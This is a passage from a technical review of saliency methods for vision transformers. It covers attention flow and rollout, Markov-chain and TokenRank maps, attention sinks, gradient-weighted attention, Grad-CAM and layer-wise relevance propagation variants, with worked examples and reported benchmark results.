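When the flow is computed only once, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do, the scores depend on which maximum flow the algorithm finds, even if this avoids the competition. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) showed this problem. In the example, the most that can flow from the class token to all three input tokens together is 1. One maximum flow sends 0.65 to *a* and 0.05 to *b*, while another sends 0.05 to *a* and 0.65 to *b*. Rollout's division is a third maximum flow, because rollout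 never sends more along an edge than the edge's weight. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that such ties are frequent in practice, and concluded that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's 2021 scores are not well defined.

Both papers repair the claim. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep a single flow but add a penalty that grows as the flow $f_e$ on an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity $u_e$:

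$$-\mu \sum_e \left( \log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e) \right).$$

This leaves exactly one best flow for any positive $\mu$. In the example, as $\mu$ shrinks, the scores approach 0.37 for *a* and 0.33 for *b*, which happen to match rollout's scores to two decimals.

The repaired scores are Shapley values, but this tells us very little about them. Metzger and colleagues call their own result trivial, and it is, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also use a sum of this kind as the payoff in their proof. Rollout's scores are Shapley values by the same construction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that they cannot be, but their proof relies on the assumption that the attention paid to an absent token goes to the other tokens, which rules out such a game.

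Faithfulness depends on the payoff being divided, which here is flow through the attention graph, not the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't do so for a map that starts from the class token, because the weights leaving that token sum to one, so the total flow to the input tokens is 1 for every image.

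Tests on text still give flow some support. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scoring words in five datasets and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. Their version of flow caused a larger fall than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while rollout caused a smaller fall than raw attention on four. On news articles, the falls were 0.35 for flow, 0.30 for raw attention and 0.25 for rollout. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients before computing the flow made the fall larger on all five datasets.

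### How far back to trace

If rollout really followed content through the network, tracing through every layer should give the best map. On images it doesn't.

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small model on a phone or sensor can choose which patches of an image to send to a large model on a server. In the small model, DeiT-Tiny, rollout concentrated on the main object, while the last layer's attention often fell on the background. Even though rollout outlined the object better, the large model classified images less accurately from patches chosen by rollout than from patches chosen by the last layer's attention, except when only a small fraction of the patches was sent.

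Im and colleagues blame the early layers, where the class token's attention looks noisy. They got the best results by multiplying only the matrices of layers 7 to 12, and a similar cut worked for two larger models. They chose this range using the same kind of accuracy test they then used for comparison, which somewhat favours the chosen range. The test measures how useful the patches are to a second model, so it gives only indirect evidence of what drove the first model's prediction.

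*Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues, introduced transition attention maps, which led to the same conclusion by a more direct test. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each row of an attention matrix sums to one, so it can serve as a set of these probabilities. The chain can be pictured as a walker who starts on the final class token and, at each layer down, moves to token *j* with probability equal to the attention weight on *j*. Rollout already describes such a walk, with an even chance of staying put at each layer.

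Yuan and colleagues start from the class token's row in the last layer, $s_0$, without mixing in the identity, and then repeat

$$s_i = 0.5\,s_{i-1} + 0.5\,s_{i-1}A_{L-i}.$$

In the example, the walker is on *a* with probability 0.9 and on *b* with probability 0.1 after the first step. After the second step, the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.46. To make the map class-specific, Yuan and colleagues multiply each token's probability by a weight computed from integrated gradients of the class score with respect to the last layer's attention.

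They tested the method on the base vision transformer by recording the model's average confidence in two separate tests, one that deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and one that restored them first.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 21.8 | 50.8 |
| Rollout | 16.6 | 59.5 |
| Gradient weights without the walk | 15.9 | 57.9 |
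| Transition attention maps, all layers | 13.1 | 61.9 |
| Transition attention maps, layers 5 to 12 | 12.8 | 63.2 |

Removing the walk makes both scores worse, so it contributes something that the gradients do not. But stopping the walk before it enters the first four layers makes both scores better. This fits poorly with the idea behind these methods, because a walk that stops at layer 5 assumes that the tokens there still represent their original patches, and tracing was meant to avoid that assumption. The most likely explanation is that attention weights in the early layers reflect how information moved so poorly that following them adds more error than it removes.

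The class-specific part has a similar weakness. The method matches gradient weights for tokens in the last layer with the walk's probabilities for tokens near the input, pairing them by position. If evidence for "cat" moved from one token to another between those layers, the weight falls on the wrong patch. The walk is also the same for "cat" and "dog", so only the weights change between the two classes.

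In *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) concluded that transition matrices alone cannot accurately explain a vision transformer. Their method combines these matrices with the patches' vectors, and on three models it beat six other methods by up to 18% in tests that included deletion and insertion. This result fits the objection that attention weights leave out the vectors they multiply.

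### TokenRank

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, let the walker take many steps through a single attention matrix. If $v_n$ is a row of probabilities that says where the walker may be after *n* steps, then

$$v_{n+1} = v_n A.$$

If a random walk starts at token *i*, its first step gives row *i* of the attention matrix, which is the usual attention map. Further steps, which Erel and colleagues call multi-bounce attention, add indirect links. For example, if token *i* attends strongly to token *j*, the second step includes the tokens that *j* attends to. If the walk is equally likely to start at any token, the first step gives the total attention each token receives (its column sum) divided by the number of tokens.

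If the walk goes on long enough, the probabilities usually settle into a steady state, a row $v$ with $vA = v$ that no longer depends on where the walker started. Erel and colleagues call this row TokenRank, after PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it, and in the same way a token ranks highly if highly ranked tokens attend to it. To guarantee a single steady state, they borrow PageRank's adjustment

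$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)\frac{1}{n}ee^\top,$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, $e$ is a column of ones and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With probability $1-\alpha$, the walker ignores the weights and jumps to a random token.

Adding the identity for the skip connection, which changed the order of the patches in rollout, has no effect on the steady state:

$$v \cdot 0.5(I + A) = 0.5v + 0.5vA = v.$$

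A random walk that stays put half the time moves more slowly, but in the long run it spends the same share of its time on each token. That guarantee doesn't apply to rollout, which takes one step through each of a few different matrices and stops long before those shares settle.

The invariance is convenient, but it also shows how much TokenRank differs from the network's computation. The model uses each attention matrix once and then computes new ones from the updated tokens, so it never takes a second step through the same matrix. Erel and colleagues accept that attention represents only direct links between tokens. They offer TokenRank as a measure of a token's overall importance within one head, to be used alongside methods that explain a prediction from end to end.

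Most of their experiments test whether the walk gives cleaner maps. They took attention from an image generator and scored how well it picked out the named object in a standard set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Mean average precision rose from 87.2 with one step of the walk to 94.3 with two. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise ten kinds of object from attention maps alone. With DINOv2's maps, the classifier's accuracy was 91.3% using column sums and 93.3% using TokenRank. These results show that the maps contain the shapes of objects, which is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

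### The masking test

Erel and colleagues did intervene on the model in one experiment. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they masked tokens in order of importance, head by head, so that no token could attend to a masked one. They then measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of masked tokens, relative to the model's normal accuracy. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster.

| Model | TokenRank | Column sum | Centre patch's attention | Class token's attention | Random order |
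|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| DINO | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Each figure averages results from two or more sizes of the model. TokenRank has the smallest area for every model, but its lead over the column sum is 0.01 for ViT, 0.03 for CLIP and DINO, and 0.07 for DINOv2. Nearly all the improvement over random masking comes from ranking tokens by the attention they receive, and the indirect links add a little. The test also favors this ranking, because masking a token makes the others redistribute the attention they gave it. Masking the most attended tokens therefore disturbs the head most, whatever those tokens contain.

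We can learn less about pixels from these results than the word "masking" suggests. A masked token stays in the network, and the skip connection carries its content to later layers. Erel and colleagues masked only the first half of the layers, so the class token could still attend to the patch in the second half. They never masked the class token or DINOv2's registers, because doing so reduced accuracy so much that the methods could no longer be compared. Each head also had its own ranking, so there was no single map of the image to test.

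TokenRank is class-agnostic, and the test records only whether the model still gets the right answer. The results therefore also cannot show that a highly ranked token supported "dog", or that it would have mattered less for "cat".

A token can also matter to the model when its image patch doesn't. Models without registers rely on attention sinks, but Jiang and colleagues moved these to other patches or outside the image with little effect on accuracy. Masking a sink may therefore greatly harm the prediction without showing that the pixels under it mattered. The DINOv2 models had registers to act as sinks, so their result is probably less affected, and TokenRank's lead is also largest on these models.

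### Where the walk ends up

A random walk concentrates on tokens that are easy to enter and hard to leave. In layer 1 of the three-token example, token *b* attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches *b* stays there. Starting from the class token, the probability of being on *b* is 0.4 after one step, 0.8 after two, and 1 in the steady state. Adding PageRank's random jumps with $\alpha = 0.85$ only lowers *b*'s share to 0.85, while *a* gets 0.08. The map would therefore highlight *b* even if it were a patch of empty sky.

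Attention sinks can act this way in real models. Suppose every other token gives the sink a weight of 0.2, and the sink gives 0.9 to itself. An ordinary attention map would score the sink at 0.2. In the steady state, the probability *p* of being on the sink satisfies

$$p = 0.2(1-p) + 0.9p,$$

so *p* is two thirds. Rollout through twelve layers with these weights would already give the sink 0.57. The more layers the method combines, the more the sink takes from everything else, unless the sink itself attends widely and passes the walker on.

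*ASAP*, a 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues, deliberately uses this to merge tokens and speed up a model. They prove that if every token gives the sink more than an equal share of its attention in every layer, the sink's total grows from layer to layer until it reaches at least the level set by that share. To find the sink, they average each attention matrix with the identity and multiply the results, as in rollout, then pick the patch with the highest score in the class token's row. Someone using rollout would call this the most important patch, but Lee and colleagues treat it as the centre of the background and merge the tokens that behave like it.

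Lee and colleagues' accuracy results suggest that the area around the sink, the highest-scoring patch, is usually more dispensable than an area chosen at random. DeiT-Base scored 81.68% when they merged the tokens around the sink and 77.64% when they merged those around a random patch. LV-ViT-S scored 82.57% with the sink and 73.61% with a random patch. This evidence does not transfer perfectly to rollout, because Lee and colleagues multiply the layers in the opposite order, from first to last, and stop as soon as a sink appears. They also merge the tokens into one instead of deleting them, so some of the content survives.

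Erel and colleagues found a related problem when they reversed the direction of the walk to find the patches that attend to a given word. Two steps gave their best object outlines, but a third step lowered precision from 94.3 to 89.8. They explain that this walk eventually settles on hubs, which tend to be background.

Sinks are not always in the background, so a user cannot simply discount the brightest patch as a sink. Lee and colleagues sorted the ImageNet validation images by how much background they contained. For the tenth of images with the least background, merging around the sink lowered accuracy by 0.56 percentage points, four times the overall drop. With hardly any background available, the sink had formed on a plain part of the object, such as knitted fabric or the front panel of a radio.

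## Making the map specific to a class: gradients and relevance propagation

A class-agnostic map can't show why a model predicted "cat" rather than "dog". If someone swapped the two classes in the final linear layer, the prediction would reverse, but every attention weight would stay the same, and so would any map made only from those weights.

In the earlier example, at full attention weight, the value of patch *a* would add 0.1 to the "dog" score and 4 to the "cat" score, and the value of patch *b* would add 5 to "dog" and −1 to "cat". Multiplying these numbers by each patch's attention weight gives its actual contribution.

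| Patch | Attention weight | Adds to "dog" | Adds to "cat" | "Cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 3.51 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The last column explains the choice by showing that patch *a* favours "cat" and patch *b* favours "dog". A correct map for "cat" alone would not fully explain it, because a patch that raised both scores equally would look important without affecting which class won.

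### Weighting attention by gradients

The missing numbers are derivatives. If the attention weight on patch *a* rises slightly, the "cat" score rises 4 times as much, so the derivative of the "cat" score with respect to that weight is 4. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 3.6 and −0.1, which exactly matches the "cat" column. The derivative therefore accounts for the value vectors, which a plain attention map leaves out. In a real network, it also accounts for the later layers, but only approximately, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change.

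Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, put such derivatives into rollout. For each head *h* in layer *l*, they compute the derivatives $\nabla A_l^h$ of the chosen class's score with respect to the attention weights. They also compute a relevance $R_l^h$ for each weight, an estimate of how much of the class score passes through it. They multiply the two entry by entry, set negative results to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the skip connection:

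$$\bar{A}_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A_l^h \odot R_l^h\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}_L \bar{A}_{L-1} \cdots \bar{A}_1.$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the superscript + sets negative numbers to zero. The saliency map is the class token's row of $C$.

A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). It replaces the relevance with the attention weight itself, so it needs only one ordinary backward pass to get the gradients. The method starts with $R = I$ and updates it at each layer:

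$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

The update multiplies $R$ by $I + \bar{A}$, so the result is again a product over layers, but the rows no longer sum to one. The entries of $\bar{A}$ can also be very small. When they are, a route that moves between tokens twice adds only the product of two small numbers, so the map is close to a plain sum of the layers' gradient-weighted attention and does little of the tracing that rollout was designed for.

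The earlier paper's tests suggest that this tracing matters less than the weighting. Chefer and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet images, highest-scoring first in one test and lowest-scoring first in another, and measured the area under the base vision transformer's accuracy curve. They made maps for both the predicted class and the true class.

| Method | Highest first, predicted / true class (lower is better) | Lowest first, predicted / true class (higher is better) |
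|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 / – | 45.6 / – |
| Rollout | 20.1 / – | 53.1 / – |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 / 33.6 | 41.5 / 42.0 |
| Basic relevance propagation | 41.9 / 41.9 | 43.5 / 43.5 |
| Relevance and gradients | 17.0 / 16.0 | 54.2 / 55.0 |

Using only the last layer raised the best score in the first column from 17.0 to 18.0, which still beats rollout through all twelve layers. Keeping the relevance but replacing the gradients with plain attention weights raised it to 18.2. Wu and colleagues also compared groups of pixels and found that gradients make attention-based maps more faithful.

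Switching from the predicted class to the true class improved both scores by about one point. The two classes are the same whenever the model is right, so the small average gain could hide a large one on the images it gets wrong. Basic relevance propagation did not improve. Its formula starts from one class's score, but Chefer and colleagues found that its maps looked much the same for every class.

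### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces feature maps, or channels, that keep the layout of the image. It weights each channel by the derivative of the class score with respect to the channel's values, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero.

The obvious way to transfer this to a vision transformer is to use the tokens that leave the last layer, but this fails. The classifier takes only the class token as input, so the derivative with respect to every patch token at that point is exactly zero. Chefer and colleagues therefore used the class token's row of attention in the last layer, with each head in the place of a channel. If $a_{hj}$ is head *h*'s weight on patch *j*, $N$ the number of patches and $y_c$ the score of class *c*, this gives

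$$w_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_{hj}}, \qquad s_j = \left(\sum_h w_h a_{hj}\right)^+.$$

Averaging the derivatives over the patches discards most of what they contribute. In the worked example, the average derivative is 2.55 for "dog" and 1.5 for "cat". Multiplying the attention weights by either number leaves patch *a* nine times as important as patch *b*. With a single head, this version of Grad-CAM therefore gives both classes the same map at a different brightness. With twelve heads, it can produce different patterns for different classes only by weighting the heads differently, which is consistent with its poor scores in the removal tests.

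### What the negative values contain

Both methods from Chefer and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging over heads. If one head's use of a patch adds 0.3 to the "cat" score and another's subtracts 0.5, together they lower the score by 0.2, but the methods drop the −0.5 and give the patch a positive score. Chefer and colleagues had criticised rollout for not letting positive and negative contributions cancel, but their rule also prevents this cancellation between heads.

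Removing negative scores also makes comparisons between classes less accurate. With signed scores, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map gives the last column of the table, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. With negatives removed, the result for patch *b* is −0.5 instead of −0.6. The error is small here, but it would be large in a photograph where the dog greatly lowers the "cat" score.

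BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026) propose in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keeps the signs. For each head in a layer, let $\alpha_{hj}$ be the class token's weight on patch *j*, $v_{hj}$ the patch's value vector and $o_h$ the head's output for the class token. The score of patch *j* is

$$s_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha_{hj}^{(l)} \left( v_{hj}^{(l)} \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_h^{(l)}} \right).$$

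The part in brackets is the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention weight, so this is gradient-weighted attention with the negative values kept. Su and Luo also flatten the attention weights by dividing the match scores by 2 before the softmax, and they add up the last eight of the twelve layers instead of multiplying them. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" has positive scores on the elephant and negative ones on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" has the reverse.

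Their measure of faithfulness is the area under the curve when patches are removed from lowest score to highest, minus the area when they are removed from highest to lowest. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, Chefer and colleagues' relevance method 0.34, AGCAM (another gradient-weighted method, which gives only positive scores) 0.37 and BiCAM 0.38. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches, with an area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165 when those patches were removed first. BiCAM scored higher overall because it was better at finding patches that could be removed without harm. Signed scores should help most with this, because they can distinguish a patch that counts against the class from one that has no effect. BiCAM's lead was larger on VOC photographs containing objects from two classes, at 0.46 against 0.43.

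This is suggestive, but BiCAM differs from AGCAM in more than its signs, and Su and Luo's ablations vary only the number of layers and how strongly the weights are flattened. On VOC, using all twelve layers raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475, and flattening the weights more strongly raised it to 0.490. Su and Luo chose the other settings, despite their lower measured faithfulness, because they produced more plausible maps, which overlapped better with the outlined objects.

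Su and Luo point out that a negative score for a patch means a small step in that direction would lower the class score, but removing the patch wouldn't necessarily raise it.

### Relevance propagation

Gradient methods start from attention weights and correct them. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Each share is called relevance. With $R_i^{(l)}$ the relevance of unit *i* in layer *l* and $f_c(x)$ the score of class *c*, conservation requires

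$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f_c(x).$$

In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If input *i* has the value $x_i$ and its weight into output *j* is $w_{ij}$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j,$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$, given the same sign as the sum, prevents division by zero.

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. One hidden unit computes $3x_1 - 2x_2 = 4$, another computes $0.5x_1 + x_2 = 2$, and the class score is their sum, 6. The hidden units therefore have relevance 4 and 2. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the inputs receive

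$$R_1 = \frac{6}{4}\times 4 + \frac{1}{2}\times 2 = 7, \qquad R_2 = \frac{-2}{4}\times 4 + \frac{1}{2}\times 2 = -1.$$

These add up to 6 and match the effect of removing each input. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 7, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 1. The rule always gives this result in a purely linear network.

A common variant, the γ-rule, multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ before computing the shares, to reduce noise in deep networks. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the inputs in the example receive 6.45 and −0.45, and as $\gamma$ grows, the scores approach 5 and 1. The scores always total 6, but only $\gamma = 0$ gives the true effects of removing the inputs. When $\gamma$ is large, $x_2$ appears to support a class that it counts against.

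### Where the division is unclear

A transformer has three operations for which the linear rule isn't enough. The first is the product of two quantities that both depend on the image, such as an attention weight and a value. If $y = uv$ with $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, multiplying each factor by its derivative assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, but the output is only 6. Chefer and colleagues proved that this method does not generally conserve total relevance in matrix products, and they rescaled the results to restore the total.

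They also had to rescale relevance at skip connections, where the total is conserved but individual values can become very large. For example, if a skip connection carries 1,000 and the attention step adds −999, the output is 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to these values assigns 1,000 to the skip connection and −999 to the attention step.

Softmax causes a different problem because part of its output has no source in its inputs. Even when every match score is zero, it gives each token an equal positive weight. Any propagation rule must either leave that part out or assign it to inputs that did not cause it.

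The last difficulty is layer normalisation, which subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling a token hardly changes the output, so the derivative in the token's own direction is almost zero, and multiplying inputs by derivatives sends back almost no relevance. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable maps. CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation, addresses both by treating the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants. This makes the normalisation step linear, and relevance flows through attention only via the value vectors.

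CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, so it gives a patch no credit for changing where other tokens attend. A patch can matter in this way even if little of its own content reaches the class token.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, tried to recover this influence by sending relevance through the attention weights too. At each product they give half the relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. They then pass the weight's half back through the softmax using a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the function by a straight line at the observed point. For match scores $x_i$ and softmax outputs $s_i$, the rule is

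$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\left(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\right).$$

If all the match scores are zero, every input gets zero relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the whole amount to a hidden constant term and count it as preserved. This is consistent, but the relevance no longer reaches any pixel.

They tested the maps on ImageNet with a base vision transformer and scored them with the same kind of difference between removal curves that Su and Luo used, where a higher score is better.

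| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP, no γ | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with γ | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with γ | 6.19 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on many altered images, so it is far slower than a backward pass. Most of AttnLRP's advantage over earlier relevance propagation comes from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, while the new treatment of softmax and products added 0.13. The γ-rule made the attributions in the two-input example less accurate, but in a vision transformer, which has many layers of noisy gradients, the noise it removes evidently matters more than the bias it adds. The theory doesn't determine how large γ should be, and Achtibat and colleagues note that tuning it is still crucial for vision transformers.

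*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions the new rules. It compares each word's relevance in BERT with the change in the model's output from masking that word alone. On sentences from film reviews, the mean correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were similar, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching off the softmax rule improved agreement most in the middle and later layers. The paper suggests that the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate when match scores are large but similar, because the attention weights are then nearly equal even if removing one token would have a large effect.

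The results were less clear when words were removed gradually. AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP on the sentences (0.83 against 0.79), but CP-LRP scored higher on the full reviews (6.75 against 6.36). A map made from the effect of masking each word alone scored only 0.78 on the sentences and 3.14 on the reviews. A map can therefore match the influence of each word on its own and still poorly predict the effect of removing many words.

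You et al. did not test vision transformers, and the evidence from images does not clearly favor either treatment of softmax. AttnLRP's lead of 0.13 in the table is small compared with the effect of γ.

Even with a suitable rule for the softmax, some relevance goes to the tokens' position vectors rather than to pixels. *Revisiting LRP* argues that methods that ignore these vectors violate conservation and lose a distinct kind of relevance that depends on where something is.

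### Transformers with windows and stages

Many newer vision transformers don't let every token attend to every other. Swin limits attention to small windows that shift between layers, and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. MaxViT alternates between local and global attention.

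These changes remove features that some saliency methods need. Rollout needs softmax attention over one fixed set of tokens, and a class token whose row becomes the map. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ten networks and could apply rollout to only two, the original base vision transformer and DeiT. Grad-CAM runs on all ten but needs a last feature map that keeps the layout of the image. On Swin, it placed its highest score inside the object in every image. On the larger of two EfficientViT models, it did so in only 55% of images, which the paper reports is worse than a randomly placed point. On that same model, the paper's own method, also called HiLRP, reached 97%, and integrated gradients, which has none of these requirements, reached 90%.

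Relevance propagation can in principle handle any of these designs, but until recently each new type of layer needed its own rule. Nishankar and colleagues observed that the designs mostly rearrange the same few operations, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value matrices; merging patches | Divide in proportion to contributions, with γ |
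| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Treat one factor as constant |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, layer normalisation | Treat the divisor or gate as constant |
| Reordering | Cutting into windows, shifting, splitting into heads | Move the relevance with the entries |

Merging patches, for example, joins four neighbouring tokens end to end, which is a reordering, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which is a linear map. If every step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps, and a network built from these four types of operation needs no new derivation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also aims to be independent of architecture, by passing relevance node by node through the graph of operations that the software records when the model runs.

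HiLRP uses CP-LRP at the attention step. In Nishankar and colleagues' ablation, CP-LRP retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's Taylor rule retained 0.29. On the base vision transformer, however, the Taylor rule's highest score fell inside the object in 78% of images, compared with 70% for HiLRP. Nishankar and colleagues accepted the worse placement because they wanted scores that divide up the prediction.

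Their most useful experiment applies AttnLRP's rules to the newer networks and uses ordinary gradients where those rules don't apply. The table gives the share of images in which the top score fell inside the object, followed by the sum of the pixel scores divided by the class score, which should equal 1.

| Network | AttnLRP with gaps: placement / sum | HiLRP: placement / sum |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 / 3.08 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
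| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.16 |

The scores sum to zero because some normalisation layers had no propagation rule. Scores of 5, −2 and −3 sum to zero but still have a clear maximum, so looking at the map or checking where its highest score falls would not reveal the fault. Reading the 5 as five points of logit would be badly wrong. HiLRP's software now stops if it reaches a normalisation layer without a rule.

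HiLRP's own relevance sums are far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation for tokens and confirm it to machine precision in a reference implementation, but between 23% and 87% of the class score is lost before relevance reaches the pixels. They attribute this loss to the γ-rule in the layers that first turn pixels into tokens and in the convolutional layers that some of these networks begin with. On EfficientViT-B2, the choice of γ changes both the map's total and its appearance. MobileViT-v2 fits none of the four types because it normalises over the whole image.

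These placement scores are also weak evidence of faithfulness. The objects in the test images are large and central, and Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed blob in the middle of the image beat every method on two related measures of placement. They also set aside a common removal-based measure because it could not distinguish any of the methods from noise on these networks. Instead, they divided 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value by removing segments in 64 random orders. On a small Swin model, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. On EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM.

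This is good evidence that HiLRP works where Grad-CAM fails. It is weaker evidence that conservation helps, because Grad-CAM conserves nothing and did just as well on Swin. The comparison also omits AttnLRP with gaps, so it doesn't show whether repairing the sums made the maps more accurate.

### Other repairs to the gradient

Several recent methods keep gradients but try to remove the misleading parts. LibraGrad, from 2024, prunes and rescales backward gradient paths so that the scores come closer to adding up to the output. LeGrad sums the gradients with respect to the attention weights over layers, without multiplying by the weights, so a large weight on an attention sink no longer makes the sink bright. But a patch that receives almost no attention from the class token can score highly, because more attention to it would have changed the prediction.

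DAVE, by Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), begins by splitting the gradient in two. For a function of the form $f(x) = g(x)\,x$, the derivative is

$$f'(x) = g(x) + g'(x)\,x.$$

The first term is the multiplier that the network applied to this input, and the second describes how that multiplier would change. In attention, $g$ corresponds to the attention weights, so keeping only the first term treats those weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Wróbel and colleagues drop the second term because it can be large and unstable even when the multiplier barely changes.

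Wróbel and colleagues then compute the map for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, turn the maps back and average them. Patterns tied to the patch grid do not rotate with the image, so averaging blurs them out, and the result has finer detail than one score per patch. In DeiT-III, DAVE's highest score fell inside the object in 65.8% of cases, against 53.8% for AttnLRP. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the model's confidence also fell more slowly than with other methods. But the averaging relies on the stable part of the map being the right part. If a prediction depends on the exact position of an edge, DAVE tends to blur out that dependence.

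*FocusViT* (2026) returns to gradient-weighted attention, gives each head its own weight and skips some layers. It selects layers by how faithful the resulting maps are on validation images. This responds to the finding that early layers often make maps worse, but tuning a method on one test of faithfulness gives it an advantage in comparisons that use the same test.

### Does conservation make a map faithful?

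Supporters of relevance propagation value conservation because it gives the scores a unit. But scores with the right total can still rank the patches wrongly, as in the earlier three-patch example. Achtibat and colleagues accept this and say a faithful division must also approximate how the original function behaves.

You et al. show that different sets of scores can satisfy conservation for the same function and input. Their example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If a network multiplies the first two inputs first, the equal-split rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, so the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by the full 24, so no scores that add up to 24 can match all three effects.

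The same dependence appeared in a small network with linear attention, trained on images of handwritten digits. Changing the order of multiplication left every output unchanged, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, as its axioms require. Although each method satisfies an axiom, neither accurately predicted the effects of removing single pixels. The correlations with those effects were 0.07 and −0.07 for the two sets of AttnLRP scores and −0.37 for integrated gradients.

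Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. The baseline used for completeness can be an average over many inputs. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

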